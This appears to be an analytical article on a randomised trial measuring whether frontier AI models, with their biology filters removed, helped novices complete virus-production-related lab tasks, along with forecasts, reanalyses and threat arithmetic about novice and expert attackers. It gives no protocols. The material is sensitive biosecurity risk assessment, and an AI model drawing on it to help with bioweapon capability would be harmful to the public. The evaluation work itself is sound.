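People in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block hazardous biology. All 153 participants took a four-hour course on using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups, so the course can't explain a difference between the groups, whereas Accenture's training might explain one in the Copilot trials. The researchers blocked AI on the control group's laptops, and only four of the 76 people in that group reported using it occasionally.

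Participants knew which group they were in, but the graders did not. Two couriers, who had no part in the design, grading or analysis, collected samples labelled with codes and mixed the two groups' samples together. The researchers registered their design before the trial, and their full analysis plan after it had started but before they knew who had been in which group. They changed some rules, including the pass mark for one task, which they cut to a fifth of its original level after the trial because the materials they had supplied made the original unrealistic. When they made that change, they still couldn't tell which group a lower mark would favour.

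### Nine people finished

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) did. The table compares the success rates, in percent, with those the researchers assumed when planning the trial.

| Task | Planned for, internet only | Planned for, AI | Actual, internet only | Actual, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
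| Warm-up: handling small volumes of liquid | – | – | 77.6 | 81.8 |
| Core: growing cells | 53 | 58 | 55.3 | 68.8 |
| Core: assembling DNA | 58.5 | 85.5 | 18.4 | 15.6 |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 42 | 63 | 11.8 | 18.2 |
| Extra: measuring a sample | – | – | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| All three core tasks | 18.8 | 40.4 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The researchers sized the trial to have 90% power to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. Two of the core tasks proved much harder than the pilots had suggested, so only four people in the AI group finished, compared with five in the internet-only group. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, but it would have needed 13 in total for a statistically significant lead.

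The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

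To get a more precise estimate, the researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounts for differences in skill between people and treats AI's effects on different tasks as related, so that tasks with many successes help to estimate the effect on tasks with few. AI multiplies the success rate by an estimated 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by an estimated 1.32 for the core sequence (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

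Both intervals include 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling). The model's estimated probability that AI helps at all with a typical task is 85.5%. That mildly supports a benefit, but the researchers chose this analysis after they had the results. More than three quarters of all successes were in the warm-up and the cell task, so the estimate depends heavily on the tasks that beginners found easiest.

### What forecasters expected

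In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. The table shows the median forecasts for the core sequence, next to the planners' assumptions and the result.

| | Internet only | AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
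|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Every predicted gain in percentage points is above the trial's confidence interval for the gain, but every predicted ratio is within the interval for the ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence that beginners find this work harder than most people thought and that AI did not add ten or twenty points to their success rate, but it is weak evidence against the view that AI doubles a small chance of success. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, yet they predicted almost the same ratio as the researchers' later model.

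The result slightly changed some forecasters' views of the danger. Parry and colleagues had also asked them for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Everyone assigned, or everyone who kept coming

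The cell task shows how a result can depend on whose outcomes a researcher counts. The main analysis kept everyone in the group they were assigned to. A second analysis kept only participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Subtracting the second set of results from the first gives the results for those who attended fewer than 35.

| People counted | AI | Internet only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
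| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points (P = 0.059) |
| Regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points (P = 0.025) |
| Everyone else | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | −1 point |

AI's effect was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold among regular attenders, but not among everyone assigned. Analysing only regular attenders leaves out people who stopped coming and so could no longer benefit from AI. It can also bias the comparison, because people decide whether to keep coming after they know their group.

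Although 64 people in each group met the rule, the two sets of 64 could still contain different kinds of people. Suppose AI has no effect and 38 of the 76 people in each group would succeed. Twelve people leave the internet-only group for summer jobs, six of whom would have succeeded. Twelve people also leave the AI group, all of whom would have failed. Among those who remain, 38 of 64 succeed with AI (59%) and 32 of 64 succeed without it (50%). The nine-point gap comes entirely from who left.

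The trial shows little sign of this, since the people left out did about equally badly in both groups, though there were only 25 of them. The rule also included anyone who finished all five tasks early, regardless of attendance, so inclusion depended partly on success. This could have affected very few people, because only nine finished even the core sequence.

The two analyses differ less than their P-values suggest. The gap is 13.6 points in one and 17.2 in the other, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. Two-sided tests would roughly double both P-values and leave the second at about 0.05, before any correction for testing several tasks.

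The complier formula is a better way to estimate the effect of using AI because it keeps everyone in the analysis. All but two people in the AI group used the models. Even if the four controls who occasionally used AI are counted as full users, the groups' rates of use differed by 92 percentage points. Dividing 13.6 points by 0.92 gives a complier effect of about 15 points.

### Results for single tasks

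Random assignment makes it fair to compare all 77 people in one group with all 76 in the other on any one task. That comparison measures how having AI for eight weeks affects whether someone finishes the task. This can differ from how much AI helps with the task itself, because participants chose what to work on, some tasks were open only to people who had passed an earlier one, and the researchers released tasks at different times.

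Participants had to succeed at the cell task before they could try the production task. The AI group finished the cell task about six days sooner on average, and 11 more of its members passed. So more people with AI could attempt production, and they probably had more time for it. The AI group succeeded at production more often, 18% against 12%, but this could have happened even if the models gave no useful advice about production.

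Comparing only the people who qualified for the production task doesn't solve the problem. Of those who passed the cell task, 14 of 53 (26%) succeeded at production with AI and 9 of 42 (21%) succeeded without it. But some of the 53 may have passed only because AI helped them, and they may be less able than the people who passed unaided. The comparison could therefore understate how much AI helped with production.

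The DNA result is also hard to interpret because participants could choose which tasks to work on. The AI group did slightly worse, with 12 successes against 14. The models may have given bad advice, or people who were doing well on other tasks may have spent less time on this one. The difference could also easily be chance.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate tests would provide, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. In a model that accounts for this, the probability that AI helped people get further is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Getting further could matter even to people who didn't finish, since they might have succeeded with more time.

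### Heavier use and success

Within the AI group, people who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at the cell task. The researchers take this as evidence against a simple relationship where more AI use leads to more success. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling had more reason to ask for help, so the result doesn't show that AI was useless.

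Suppose half of the group are quick learners who seldom consult AI and have a 70% chance of success. The other half would have a 40% chance without AI, but they consult it constantly and it raises their chance to 70%. Heavy and light users then succeed equally often, even though AI has raised the group's success rate by 15 points, about the size of the gap in the cell task.

The estimate was also imprecise. Each additional standard deviation of use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73. Participants' scores on a reasoning test predicted success much more clearly, and reasoning ability could easily affect how often someone needs to ask for help.

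### Why AI did not help more

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to Luca Righetti of METR, one of the trial's authors. But in the trial, o3 and similar models made little difference to the number of novices who finished the core sequence.

One possible reason is tacit knowledge, skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words, though it doesn't explain the pattern across tasks very well. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because videos can show hand techniques. But the cell task, where the researchers had expected tacit knowledge to matter a great deal, had the most successes of the core tasks and the largest gain from AI. The DNA task, which required important choices at a computer before any hands-on work,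 was the only one of the five in which the AI group did worse.

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined that task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), using the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They found that only 29 people had made choices that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as choosing the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, so the original count made the practical work look like the main obstacle.

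The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, instead of 12 in 56, or 21%. The 29 were probably more careful or better informed than the others, so the others might have succeeded less often even with better advice. Still, the reanalysis is good evidence that wrong choices at a computer stopped many people before their practical skill mattered.

Rodriguez and colleagues blame both bad advice and weak prompts. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions much better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, but the original trial suggests that better answers to old questions don't guarantee that more beginners would finish.

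Participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. The true share is probably lower, because the count left out images sent to Claude. The researchers accept that the trial may understate what people with more practice could achieve. Participants had only four hours of training, and the course avoided examples from the study.

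Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think the models helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

Righetti thinks the trial suggests that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from AI's test scores. He also warns that such trials may underestimate AI's effect outside them, because people can take months to learn to use a model and other companies can take months to build tools around it. Active Site says the results give "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is fair if "large" means the 15 or 20 points that forecasters and planners had expected.

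The trial was also easier in some ways than an attack would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But participants couldn't email an expert or post a question on a forum. These conditions applied to both groups, so they don't bias the comparison, but AI might help more or less under different conditions.

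### Novices or experts

Some critics think the trial studied the wrong people. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so AI may let them do something dangerous long before it lets a beginner do so. A company that waits for beginners to succeed could miss that earlier point. Past attackers also had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with science degrees, and investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States on a senior biodefence researcher.

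The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them, but AI could add more attacks by helping the few experts. If one person in a million would attempt an attack, a country of 300 million people, including 200,000 with doctorates in biology, would have about 300 novice attackers and an average of 0.2 expert attackers. If AI raised a novice's chance of success from zero to one in 10,000, it would add 0.03 expected successful attacks. If it raised an expert's chance from 10% to 30%, it would add 0.04.

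These figures are invented, but they show why the dispute is hard to settle. The danger from novices could depend on a chance of success that is far too small to detect in a trial of 153 people, and the danger from experts depends on how many of them want to do harm, which no trial of AI can measure.

Righetti agrees that the trial directly tested only one threat, and he wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. He expects these trials to be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and potentially more dangerous research needs closer oversight. Experts also vary far more than beginners do, so comparing two small groups of them would give very noisy results.

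One remedy is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and to have half of them start with AI. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in experience, as it did in METR's developer trials. But experts who use AI first may do better on the second task because they remember what they learned from the AI, which would make AI look less useful.

### Running it again

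The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. AI companies released four new leading models while it was under way. Righetti therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from product releases, and using them to check whether quicker tests predict what people can do. If a trial found a problem, a company could still tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released, unless it had published the model for anyone to download.

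Active Site says it is committed to repeating and refining the method, and thinks it could be extended to people with more training, such as PhD students. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat with 2026 models would find. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish the core sequence, slightly more than in 2025. A trial of the same size would have almost no chance of distinguishing 7% from 5%. Doing so would take well over a thousand people in each group.

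A trial of this size would almost certainly detect a much larger effect, such as 25% of the AI group finishing compared with 5% of the internet-only group. The forecasters said such a result would raise their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. To detect smaller effects without recruiting thousands of people, researchers could give participants more time or use the furthest step each person reached as the main measure. But reaching a later step is a less direct measure of whether someone could do the whole job.
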